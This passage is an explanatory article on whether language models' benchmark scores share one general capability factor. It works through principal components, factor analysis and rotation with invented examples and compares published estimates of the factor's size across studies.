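# The General Capability Factor in Language Model Benchmark Scores, and Whether It Has Weakened Since 2020

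## What does it mean for benchmark scores to share one general factor?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Most benchmarks test a particular domain, such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge. But a model that scores higher than others in mathematics usually scores higher in programming and general knowledge too, so a single number per model can reproduce much of a large table of results. This number measures the general factor. Psychologists developed the methods for finding such a factor and measuring its size in the twentieth century, for tests of human ability. Researchers now apply the same methods to language models' benchmark scores.

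The pattern in human tests goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which compared boys at an English preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Spearman calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, a number that is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 (tones and music) to 0.83 (classics and French). He concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

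A battery is the set of tests or benchmarks in one analysis. It shows a positive manifold if every pair of them correlates positively. Psychologists have repeatedly found positive manifolds in human data. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Warne and Burningham surveyed many datasets and found an average of almost half, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society.

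### From a table of scores to a first component

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely models' scores vary on them, so the first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mathematics scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25.8, so A's 20 becomes −1.16 and D's 80 becomes +1.16. Each of the three columns now has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3.

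The correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of each model's two standardised scores, divided by the number of models minus one. Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.85, mathematics and knowledge at 0.80, and coding and knowledge at 0.71. The correlation matrix R contains these numbers, with 1s on the diagonal because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. All three correlations are positive, so this small battery has a positive manifold.

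The last step is to find the best single summary of the three columns, called the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across the models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Its weights here are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.56 for knowledge. It gives models A, B, C and D values of −1.66, −1.08, 1.20 and 1.54, which have a variance of 2.57.

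In matrix terms the list of weights is an eigenvector of R, meaning a list v that R only stretches or shrinks: Rv = λv. The multiplier λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the component. A matrix for three benchmarks has three eigenvalues, here 2.57, 0.30 and 0.13, and they always add up to the number of benchmarks, K. The variance share is therefore

share = λ₁ / K,

which in the example is 2.57/3, or 86% of total variance. These are the definitions that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied to language models released between 2019 and 2025.

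A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it is tied to the component, and papers report loadings on two scales. Krakauer reports the entries of the eigenvector. Other researchers multiply each entry by the square root of λ₁ to get the correlation between the benchmark and the component (0.96, 0.92 and 0.90 in the example). Krakauer's five core benchmarks have loadings of 0.44 to 0.46, which look modest but are about 0.95 on the correlation scale. The squares of the eigenvector's entries add up to 1, so five equal entries would each be only 0.447.

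A large first component with positive loadings on every benchmark shows that the scores are correlated, but not why. A single underlying ability is only one possible explanation.

### What the variance share depends on

A simple case shows what moves the share. Suppose that all pairs among K benchmarks have the same correlation r. Every row of R then holds a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r, so multiplying R by a list of ones returns 1 + (K − 1)r in every position. Equal weights are thus an eigenvector, with that number as the eigenvalue. The other K − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − r, and the total is K, as it should be. Dividing the first eigenvalue by K gives

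share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With four benchmarks and r = 0.90, the first component's share of the variance is 3.7/4, or 92.5%. With r = 0.73, it is 3.19/4, or about 80%. Both average correlations occur in Krakauer's data, where the full calculation gave nearly the same shares, 92% and 80%. When the correlations are uneven, putting their average into the formula gives a lower bound on the share, because the first component has at least as much variance as any candidate, including the equally weighted sum.

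The formula can also be written as r + (1 − r)/K, which is the correlation r plus a term that shrinks as the number of benchmarks K grows. Because of the second term, the first component explains a quarter of the variance even when four benchmarks are uncorrelated.

| Correlation r | Share with K = 4 | Share with K = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 54% |
| 0.73 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 92.5% | 91% |

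At r = 0.50, the general factor's share of variance is eight percentage points larger with four benchmarks than with twelve, although the benchmarks are equally correlated in both batteries. This inflation from using fewer benchmarks shrinks as correlations rise, so it matters most where the general factor is weakest. The fifteen correlations in Spearman's table average 0.61, which gives a share of at least 68%. That is above the usual human range, but about six of those points come from his having only six measures.

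The share uses the first eigenvalue and ignores how the rest of the variance divides among the others. Effective dimensionality uses all of them. Krakauer computes it as the participation ratio,

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_K²).

For the invented table this is 9 / (6.61 + 0.09 + 0.02), or 1.34. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality* that d is 1 when the variables are perfectly correlated, since they need only one dimension, and K when they are uncorrelated. Values in between are also meaningful, and 1.34 means that the three benchmarks vary almost as if they were one.

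Effective dimensionality, d, depends only on the number of benchmarks, K, and the average squared correlation between them, m. The squared eigenvalues of the correlation matrix R have the same sum as its squared entries, so d = K / (1 + (K − 1)m). Four benchmarks that all correlate at r = 0.90 have an effective dimensionality of 1.17, which rises to 1.54 at r = 0.73. A fall in the general factor's share of the variance and a rise in d therefore usually reflect the same change in the correlations, and it would be a mistake to count them as two pieces of evidence. Adding benchmarks also raises d when the correlations stay the same. At r = 0.50, it is 2.3 for four benchmarks and 3.2 for twelve. Because squaring ignores the signs of the correlations, a set of benchmarks with many negative correlations can have the same d as one whose correlations are all positive.

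### How many components are more than noise

A correlation matrix for K benchmarks always has K eigenvalues, and these would be unequal even if the scores were random numbers, so analysts need a rule for deciding which components to keep. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep those with an eigenvalue above 1. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single benchmark.

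The Kaiser rule ignores the number of models. When there are few, unrelated benchmarks correlate by chance, which is enough to push the first eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one and computing their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the corresponding random eigenvalues, usually their 95th percentile. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied this method to 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The thresholds were 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. The real eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, so Zhu kept one component. The Kaiser rule gave the same answer, but a different criterion, which accepts any factor that improves the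 statistical fit, gave four.

The number of models matters more than it may seem. With only four models, two benchmarks with normally distributed, unrelated scores are as likely to show a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9 as one between 0 and 0.1. So if the invented table held real results, its 86% would be very weak evidence of a general factor.

### Components and factors

Principal components summarise all the variance in the table, including variance that belongs to a single benchmark. Some of that is real but narrow skill, and some is error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that treating components as capabilities amounts to assuming that benchmarks have no errors of their own. For language models this would mean that the wording of the instructions, or the answer format one benchmark demands, never distorts a score. Factor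 analysis drops the assumption. In its simplest form the model for benchmark j is

standardised score = λⱼ × f + eⱼ,

where f is the model's position on the common factor, λⱼ is the loading (the symbol is the same as for an eigenvalue, by an unfortunate convention) and eⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to f and to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is simply the product of their loadings. The correlation matrix then looks like a multiplication table apart from its diagonal, as the textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* observes.

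With three benchmarks, the loadings can be calculated by hand. The squared loading of mathematics is its correlation with coding times its correlation with knowledge, divided by the correlation between coding and knowledge, which gives 0.85 × 0.80 / 0.71 = 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.75 for coding and 0.67 for knowledge. Each squared loading is the fraction of that benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, and the average is 79%. The first principal component accounts for 86% of the variance in the same table, seven points more, because it also includes some benchmark-specific variance.

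If all K tests correlate equally at r, every factor loading is the square root of r, so the factor's share of total variance is exactly r. The first principal component's share is larger by (1 − r)/K. With four tests and r = 0.40, the factor's share is 40% and the component's is 55%. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, reported the same two figures for four cognitive tests taken by thousands of British adults, using a factor model that allowed a small extra correlation between two of the tests. A reader who saw the two figures in separate papers might well think they came from different populations.

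Factor analysts often report a factor's share of common variance instead, meaning its share of the variance that all the extracted factors together explain. In Zhu's three-factor analysis of twelve benchmarks, the squared loadings sum to 7.79 on the first factor, 2.34 on the second and 0.32 on the third. The first factor therefore explains 7.79/10.45, or 74.5%, of the common variance and 7.79/12, or 65%, of the total variance. The first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance. All three percentages are correct, but the 74.5% depends on the decision to extract three factors, since with only one factor the share of common variance is 100% by definition.

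### Domain factors beneath the general one

Spearman already knew that one factor could not fully explain how test scores correlate. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair correlated with the element common to the French pair at only 0.86. He squared this to get an overlap of 74% and attributed the remaining 26% to something specific to each pair. The equivalent for language models is a domain factor, which benchmarks in one domain, such as mathematics or coding, share with each other but not with the other benchmarks.

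An analyst can represent this general tendency by fitting a factor for each domain and letting the factors correlate, which is called an oblique rotation. The general tendency then appears in the correlations between factors. Burnell and colleagues used this method on 29 language models in 2023. According to Kearns, their comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with a language-modelling factor and at 0.51 with a reasoning factor. An orthogonal rotation instead forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu objects that when the data have a strong general factor, this spreads the shared variance over several factors, so no single factor measures it.

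A bifactor model makes the general factor explicit. Each benchmark has one loading on a general factor and a second on its domain factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated with one another:

standardised score = (general loading × g) + (domain loading × s) + specific part.

Here g is the language model's position on the general factor and s is its position on the domain factor. The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac settled on a similar statistical model for language models in 2024. According to Kearns, it has one factor that loads heavily on every benchmark and another for reading, writing and domain knowledge.

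The usual summary of a bifactor model is omega hierarchical, the fraction of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor. A language model's total score is the sum of its standardised benchmark scores, similar to a leaderboard average. Omega hierarchical equals the square of the summed general-factor loadings divided by the variance of the total scores.

If six benchmarks, three in mathematics and three in coding, each have a general loading of 0.8 and a domain loading of 0.4, then 64% of each benchmark's variance is general, 16% belongs to its domain and 20% is specific to the benchmark. The general loadings sum to 4.8, so the general factor contributes 4.8², or 23.04, to the variance of the total score. The two domains add 1.44 each and the specific parts add 1.20 together, which brings the variance to 27.12. Omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of that variance,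 is 23.04/27.12, or 0.85. It is higher than 64% because domain-specific and benchmark-specific differences partly cancel when scores are added, whereas the general factor moves every score in the same direction.

That one battery yields four defensible sizes for its general factor:

| Measure | Size |
|---|---|
| General factor, share of total variance | 64% |
| First principal component, share of total variance | 75% |
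| General factor, share of common variance | 80% |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.85 |

The same example shows how counting components can mislead. Benchmarks in the same domain correlate at 0.80 and benchmarks in different domains at 0.64, which makes the second eigenvalue 0.68. An analyst using the Kaiser rule or parallel analysis would keep one component and might report that the battery measures a single ability, although it was built with two domain factors. The correlations also do not prove that a general factor generated them. A model with no general factor produces the same matrix if it has a mathematics factor and a coding factor, each with loadings of 0.89, that correlate at 0.80.

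### Ability and shared variation

How able language models are is a separate question from how far their abilities vary together, as the invented table shows. If every score in it rose by 15 points, all four models would improve on every benchmark, but the standardised scores, the correlations and the first component's 86% share of the variance would stay the same, because standardising removes the averages before the analysis starts. If instead A and D swapped coding scores in the original table, every benchmark would keep its average, so the group would be no better or worse. But coding would now correlate at −0.42 with mathematics and −0.14 with knowledge. The first component would still account for 66% of the variance, more than in most human data, but it would no longer be a general factor, because coding would load on it with the opposite sign from the other two benchmarks.

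Language model scores have risen steeply since 2020, but the general factor could have grown, shrunk or held steady, because its size depends on how the models in a group differ from one another. In Krakauer's data, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between one group of models and the next, while the first component's share of total variance fell from 92% to 77%.

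## How large is the general factor in published analyses?

In most published analyses that cover a broad mix of language models, one dimension accounts for about 65 to 80% of the total variance in benchmark scores. But the first study of this kind did not report a general factor, and several later figures changed for reasons that have little to do with the models.

### Three factors in the models of 2020 to early 2023

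Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models released between May 2020 and January 2023. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. They had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The scores came from HELM, a large public suite of language tasks. The researchers kept 27 of its 34 tasks, leaving out those that had many missing scores, had no clear cognitive content or nearly duplicated another task.

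The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Nearly all were positive, but scores on judging the sentiment of film reviews correlated at −0.25 with scores on LSAT reasoning questions. The tasks therefore fell slightly short of a positive manifold, in which every correlation is positive.

Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors. They chose this number using the Hull method, which identifies the point where another factor would improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. After an oblique rotation, one factor covered comprehension (answering questions about a passage, summarising news), one covered reasoning (mathematics, abstract patterns) and one covered language modelling (predicting how a text continues). The factors accounted for 33, 31 and 17% of the variance, respectively. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

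The 33% cannot be compared directly with the 75% or 80% of later studies to show that the general factor has doubled, because the three-factor solution divides the shared variance among correlated factors. The 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so their first principal component must account for at least 58% of the total variance. The correlations between the factors are 0.51 (comprehension and reasoning), 0.43 (comprehension and language modelling) and 0.22 (reasoning and language modelling). Applying the hand calculation for three benchmarks to these three factors gives squared loadings on a general factor of 1.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for reasoning and 0.19 for language modelling. The general factor would therefore be almost identical to comprehension. This estimate is rough because, with 29 models, the confidence interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

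The three-factor model also fitted the data badly. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the gap between the correlations a model implies and the observed ones, was 0.26. Values above 0.08 count as poor. The researchers therefore urged caution. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors.

However, the second analysis used the same 29 models, and its published factor scores depend heavily on a few of them. On reasoning, the two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.58 and 3.11, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. The top two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the variance. These differences may well be real,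 because training a model to follow instructions moves it away from pure text prediction. But two of the three factors mostly separate one or two unusual models from the rest, which is weak evidence for a lasting structure.

### One dominant factor in larger samples

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed many more models, using scores from a database run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. They chose twelve tests to match four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The database held 3,862 models, but many were slight variants of one another, and counting near-copies as separate cases could inflate the correlations. The strictest of their three filters left 591 models, which they regarded as the relatively distinct ones available in the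 first half of 2024.

The twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across the tests and 94% of the variance in total scores (an omega hierarchical of 0.94). These figures are slightly inconsistent, because twelve tests with that average correlation and omega hierarchical imply that the general factor accounts for at least 71% of the variance across the tests, and the first principal component for at least 75%. The 66% may have been calculated differently. It seems safest to put the general factor's share between two thirds and three quarters.

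Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with a general factor and four group factors, one each for quantitative ability, fluid reasoning, knowledge, and reading and writing. The model failed because a group factor requires tests that still correlate with one another after accounting for the general factor, and the quantitative and fluid reasoning tests did not. The fluid reasoning tests were also a poor match for that ability, since two of them consisted of mathematical reasoning and none used the picture puzzles that psychologists prefer. The knowledge tests did still correlate with the reading and writing tests, so the researchers merged the two sets into one group factor. These two abilities overlap similarly in humans, with a correlation of 0.91 in one sample of 6,701 schoolchildren.

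An average correlation of 0.73 is far above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests, but measurement error explains a little under half of the gap. Random error in scores pulls correlations towards zero. A test's reliability is the fraction of its score variance that is not random error. The language model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because they were long, with a median of 300 questions. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability estimates what it would be without error. This raises the human figure from about 0.48 to 0.61, but the language model figure only from 0.73 to 0.75.

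The narrow range of tests in the battery accounts for some of the rest. None of the twelve tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. When psychologists restrict human tests to the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests, the average correlation rises to between 0.55 and 0.60.

An earlier version of the work, which Ilić posted alone in 2023, reported a general factor that explained 85% of the variance. It used different data, from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, and the older GLUE leaderboard, with only 88 models. It also fitted a single factor and no group factors, so everything the tests had in common counted as general. The average loading was 0.92, whose square is 0.85. Because the tests, the sample and the statistical model all changed, the drop from 85% to 66% in a year does not show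 whether language models had changed.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. They wanted a compact measure of capability that could predict how models would do on harder tasks. Their main sample was 77 base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all eight. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97% of the variance.

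The mix of models in the sample helps to explain the second and third components. Ruan and colleagues deliberately included model families trained on code. One of these models, CodeLlama-34b, solved 48% of the problems on the programming benchmark HumanEval, while the larger general-purpose Llama-2-70b solved 30%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, CodeLlama scored 76% and Llama 2 scored 87%. The first component would probably have been larger in a sample without code specialists. Predictions from three components were generally more reliable than predictions from one.

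The 80% is not strictly comparable with the other shares, because Ruan and colleagues centred the scores on their means but did not standardise them, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores carried more weight. HellaSwag scores ranged from 27 to 89%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, ranged only from 32 to 60%. TruthfulQA was also the benchmark that fitted the general pattern least well. In the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest, while HellaSwag scores rose from 27 to 70%. Standardising would have given TruthfulQA the same weight as the other benchmarks.

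### A Danish battery and two public leaderboards

All of these batteries were mainly in English. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 models on eight tasks in Danish, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, reading comprehension, summarizing news and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance.

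The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 95%, for "one strong underlying factor". This is the factor's share of common variance, from a factor analysis whose first two eigenvalues are 5.9 and 0.3. The first eigenvalue is equivalent to 74% of the total variance in the eight tasks, almost the same as the first component's 75%.

Some of this factor is probably knowledge of Danish. The models differed greatly in how much Danish text they had seen, and a model that knows Danish poorly will do badly on all eight tasks whatever its other abilities. The overall Danish scores correlated at only about 0.5 with two English leaderboards, which suggests the Danish ranking is not just a copy of the English one. However, these comparisons rest on 12 and 15 models, and one confidence interval includes negative values.

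Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, had by far the largest samples, with 3,792 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 1,543 on the second. He used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a structure specified in advance reproduces the observed correlations. His structure was a single general factor. Where it fitted badly, he added residual correlations, which allow selected pairs of benchmarks to correlate beyond what the general factor explains.

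On the first leaderboard, the loadings ranged from 0.66 for TruthfulQA to 0.997 for ARC, a set of school science questions. The squares of the six loadings average 0.77, so the factor accounts for 77% of the total variance. Allowing two residual correlations improved the fit. The correlation between general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics was 0.40, plausibly because MMLU contains many science and mathematics questions. The correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA was −0.56, which Federiakin attributes to a conflict between loosely defined common sense and factual accuracy. Even with these correlations, the RMSEA was 0.21, well into the poor range, so one factor does not fully describe how the benchmarks relate to one another.

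The factor was smaller on the second leaderboard, which had harder benchmarks. Its squared loadings averaged 59% on the raw scores and 53% after a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The fit was much better, with an RMSEA of 0.05 to 0.06. Two benchmarks, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and a harder version of MMLU, had loadings above 0.95. After the correction, the other four had loadings between 0.52 and 0.63. The factor is therefore close to whatever BBH and the harder MMLU have in common.

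The scale of the scores changed between the two leaderboards, so the fall from 77 to 53% may not mean that newer models are less uniform. For the second leaderboard, Federiakin converted the scores to log-odds. On that scale the step from 0.1 to 1% is as large as the step from 1 to 9%, so tiny differences between models that solve almost nothing count heavily. On the competition mathematics problems, the average log-odds corresponds to a score below 2%. The effect is clearest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average was equivalent to 29% before the guessing correction, not far above the 25% expected from chance, and to about 2% after it. Its loading fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

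Federiakin considers the correction an improvement because the reliability of the models' factor scores rose from 0.58 to 0.79. That may be right for ranking models, but the correction also changes the estimated size of the general factor by six points for the same 1,543 models. Another analysis of the second leaderboard puts the leading dimension at 75.6%.

The residual correlations on the second leaderboard are also unstable. Federiakin found them with a procedure that repeatedly adds whichever pair most improves the fit. It selected five pairs on the raw scores and four on the corrected scores, with only two pairs in common. After accounting for the general factor, reasoning about long stories has a slight negative correlation with following explicit formatting instructions and a slight positive correlation with graduate-level science. The other pairs depend too much on the scoring rule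 to count as evidence for domain factors.

### More recent models and the results together

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, to the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. All ten loadings were above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in every benchmark. A first principal component from the same scores would account for slightly more of the total variance, about 77 or 78% if the benchmarks were equally correlated.

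The factor may be less general than the 75% figure makes it look. The paper's main contribution is a new battery, NeuroCognition, adapted from three psychological tests of reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across ten models, average scores on it correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. But one part, a version of Raven's matrices that involves completing a pattern of pictures, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, which also uses abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had scores on both. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying thing. If so, part of the 75% reflects what benchmark designers have chosen to test, and a battery with more visual puzzles might well give a smaller figure.

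Other analyses of recent models mostly give similar numbers. Zhu's first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and Kearns reports 72%, but the research organisation Epoch AI found about half.

The table below gives the share of total variance when more than one measure is available for a study. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published correlations or loadings, and a dash marks a detail not needed for the comparison.

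| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors | None reported; first component at least 58%* |
| Ilić, 2023 version | – | – | One factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | General factor plus one group factor | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, scores not standardised | Nearly 80% |
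| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | First component | 75% |
| Federiakin, first leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | One-factor confirmatory model | 77%* |
| Federiakin, second leaderboard | 1,543 | 6 | One-factor confirmatory model, log-odds | 53 to 59%* |
| Second leaderboard, other analysis | – | 6 | – | 75.6% |
| Kearns | – | – | – | 72% |
| Epoch AI | – | – | – | About half |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component | 79.4% |
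| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |

Eight of the twelve rows lie between 65 and 80%. They come from different research groups, samples of 77 to several thousand models, and batteries that only partly overlap, so the existence of one dominant factor in broad samples does not depend on any single choice of data. The rows are not fully independent, though, because several use Hugging Face's leaderboards, and the same few benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, recur in the studies from before 2025.

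The table cannot show whether the factor has grown or shrunk, because the battery, the models and the method usually all change from one row to the next, and each can move the share by more than any plausible trend. Alongside their own Danish results, Holm and colleagues used the same method to analyse four other sets of leaderboard scores, all updated in January 2025. Even with the method and date of collection held constant, the first factor's share of common variance ranged from 77% on a Scandinavian collection of 24 tests to 97% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. On HELM Lite, a smaller relative of the suite that Burnell and colleagues used, the second factor accounted for 19%, a quarter of the first factor's share.

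Treating each row as a snapshot of its year is also a problem, because most of these samples are cumulative. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models include Llama 3, released in 2024, but also GPT-Neo and OPT, from 2021 and 2022. A change that affected only the newest models would barely show up in such a mixture. To detect a trend, a researcher has to divide the models by release date and compare the groups on the same benchmarks with the same method.

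## How do the method and the choice of benchmarks change the reported size?

Before comparing models, an analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, whether to study single benchmarks or groups of them, and how to handle missing scores. Some of these decisions can change the reported size of the general factor by twenty percentage points or more, even for the same models.

### Eight factors or one

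*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied principal axis factoring to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors. Haznitrama and colleagues applied the same method to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor.

| Factor in Maimon and colleagues | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Recognising paraphrases, judging sentiment |
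| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Long documents | Reading, retrieval and summarising |
| Truthful instruction following | Answering without repeating misconceptions |
| Specialist knowledge | Medical and legal questions |
| Social and ethical judgment | Rating how toxic a comment is |
| Precision | Faithful summaries, mathematics |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Hard science and legal questions |

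Part of the difference comes from the rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser rule (an eigenvalue above 1) together with a target of 85% of the variance, and neither accounts for chance. With 44 tasks, a component passes the Kaiser rule if it carries more than 1/44, or 2.3%, of the total variance. In a table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 and the largest would exceed 3. Fewer noise components would pass in real data, because a strong first component leaves less variance for noise, but some of the eight factors could still be noise. The 85% target can also keep too many components. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis supports only one component, but it carries 79.4% of the total variance, so an 85% target would also require the second, which carries 7.6%.

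Parallel analysis can also err in the opposite direction, by missing real factors. Zhu's first component leaves only 2.47 of the total variance of 12 for the other eleven components. A second component would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass its threshold, so a real but modest domain factor could not have passed.

Different criteria can support different numbers of factors for the same table of scores. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several criteria to eight safety benchmarks. The comparative fit index, which measures how well a factor model reproduces the correlations, supported three factors. One version of parallel analysis also supported three, but another supported two. No number of factors gave a close fit by the RMSEA.

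The average correlation depends heavily on which benchmarks are chosen. It is only 0.10 among the same eight benchmarks, against 0.79 among Zhu's twelve. Those of the eight that measure refusal correlated at 0.78 on average after the researchers reversed the sign of one benchmark. A general factor that dominates tests of knowledge and skill does not necessarily extend to tests of safe behaviour.

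The number of factors is also a poor guide to the size of the first one. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, yet up to three components pass parallel analysis. Kearns kept five factors, although Zhu reports that the first factor in Kearns's data carries 72% of the common variance. With more models, the eigenvalues of random data lie closer to 1, so weaker factors pass. A study may therefore find more factors than an earlier one because it sampled more models.

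### How rotation spreads out a general factor

After choosing eight factors, Maimon and colleagues rotated them with varimax, an orthogonal rotation that tends to produce factors that each load strongly on a few tasks and weakly on the rest. Such factors are easier to name, but the rotation also makes a factor that loads on every task less likely to appear.

The three mathematics and three coding benchmarks from the earlier example correlate at 0.80 within a domain and 0.64 between domains. Two uncorrelated factors can reproduce these correlations with more than one set of loadings. The table gives the loadings before and after a varimax rotation.

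| | First factor, before | Second factor, before | First factor, after | Second factor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mathematics benchmark | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Each coding benchmark | 0.85 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of total variance | 72% | 8% | 40% | 40% |

The correlation between a mathematics and a coding benchmark is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Before rotation this is 0.85 × 0.85 − 0.28 × 0.28, and afterwards it is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80. Both come to 0.64. The rotation replaces a general factor that accounts for 72% of the total variance with two domain factors that account for 40% each, without changing the models or the correlations.

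Eight factors after such a rotation are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. When Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their result, removing 30% of the models turned the factors by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task turned them by at most 2.4 degrees. This is good evidence that the eight-dimensional space does not depend on a few models or tasks, but it does not show whether one direction within that space dominates the others.

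Some of the factors probably also reflect how the researchers assembled the battery. Nine of the 44 tasks come from GLUE, an older collection of short language tasks, and five of these load mainly on the first factor. Including several similar tasks in a battery tends to produce a factor for them. Most of the factors also separate classification tasks from tasks that require written answers. The researchers used an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, to grade the written answers, so any bias toward certain models would make scores on those tasks correlate. The sixth factor is weak. Its largest loading is 0.38, so it accounts for at most 14% of the variance in any task.

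### Single benchmarks or groups of benchmarks

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports two analyses of the same corpus, and the first component's share of the variance is roughly twice as large in one as in the other. The corpus combines results from 30 benchmarks that test AI agents on tasks such as fixing software or operating a website. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results to the model.

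In one analysis, the researchers sorted the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces, and function calling (choosing and using software tools). They estimated one ability per model in each group, and the first component explained 54.8% of the variance across 55 models. In the other analysis, they ranked 162 to 169 models on individual benchmarks, using four different requirements for how many models a benchmark had to cover. The first component explained only 25.0 to 33.5% of the variance.

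Some of this gap arises because the grouped analysis has fewer variables. If all pairs of benchmarks correlated equally, shares of 25.0 to 33.5% would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.16 to 0.31. At a correlation of 0.25, five benchmarks would give a share of 40% even without grouping.

Averaging raises the share further, because the parts of the scores peculiar to single benchmarks partly cancel, as they do in total scores. If all benchmarks correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of m benchmarks correlate at

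m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

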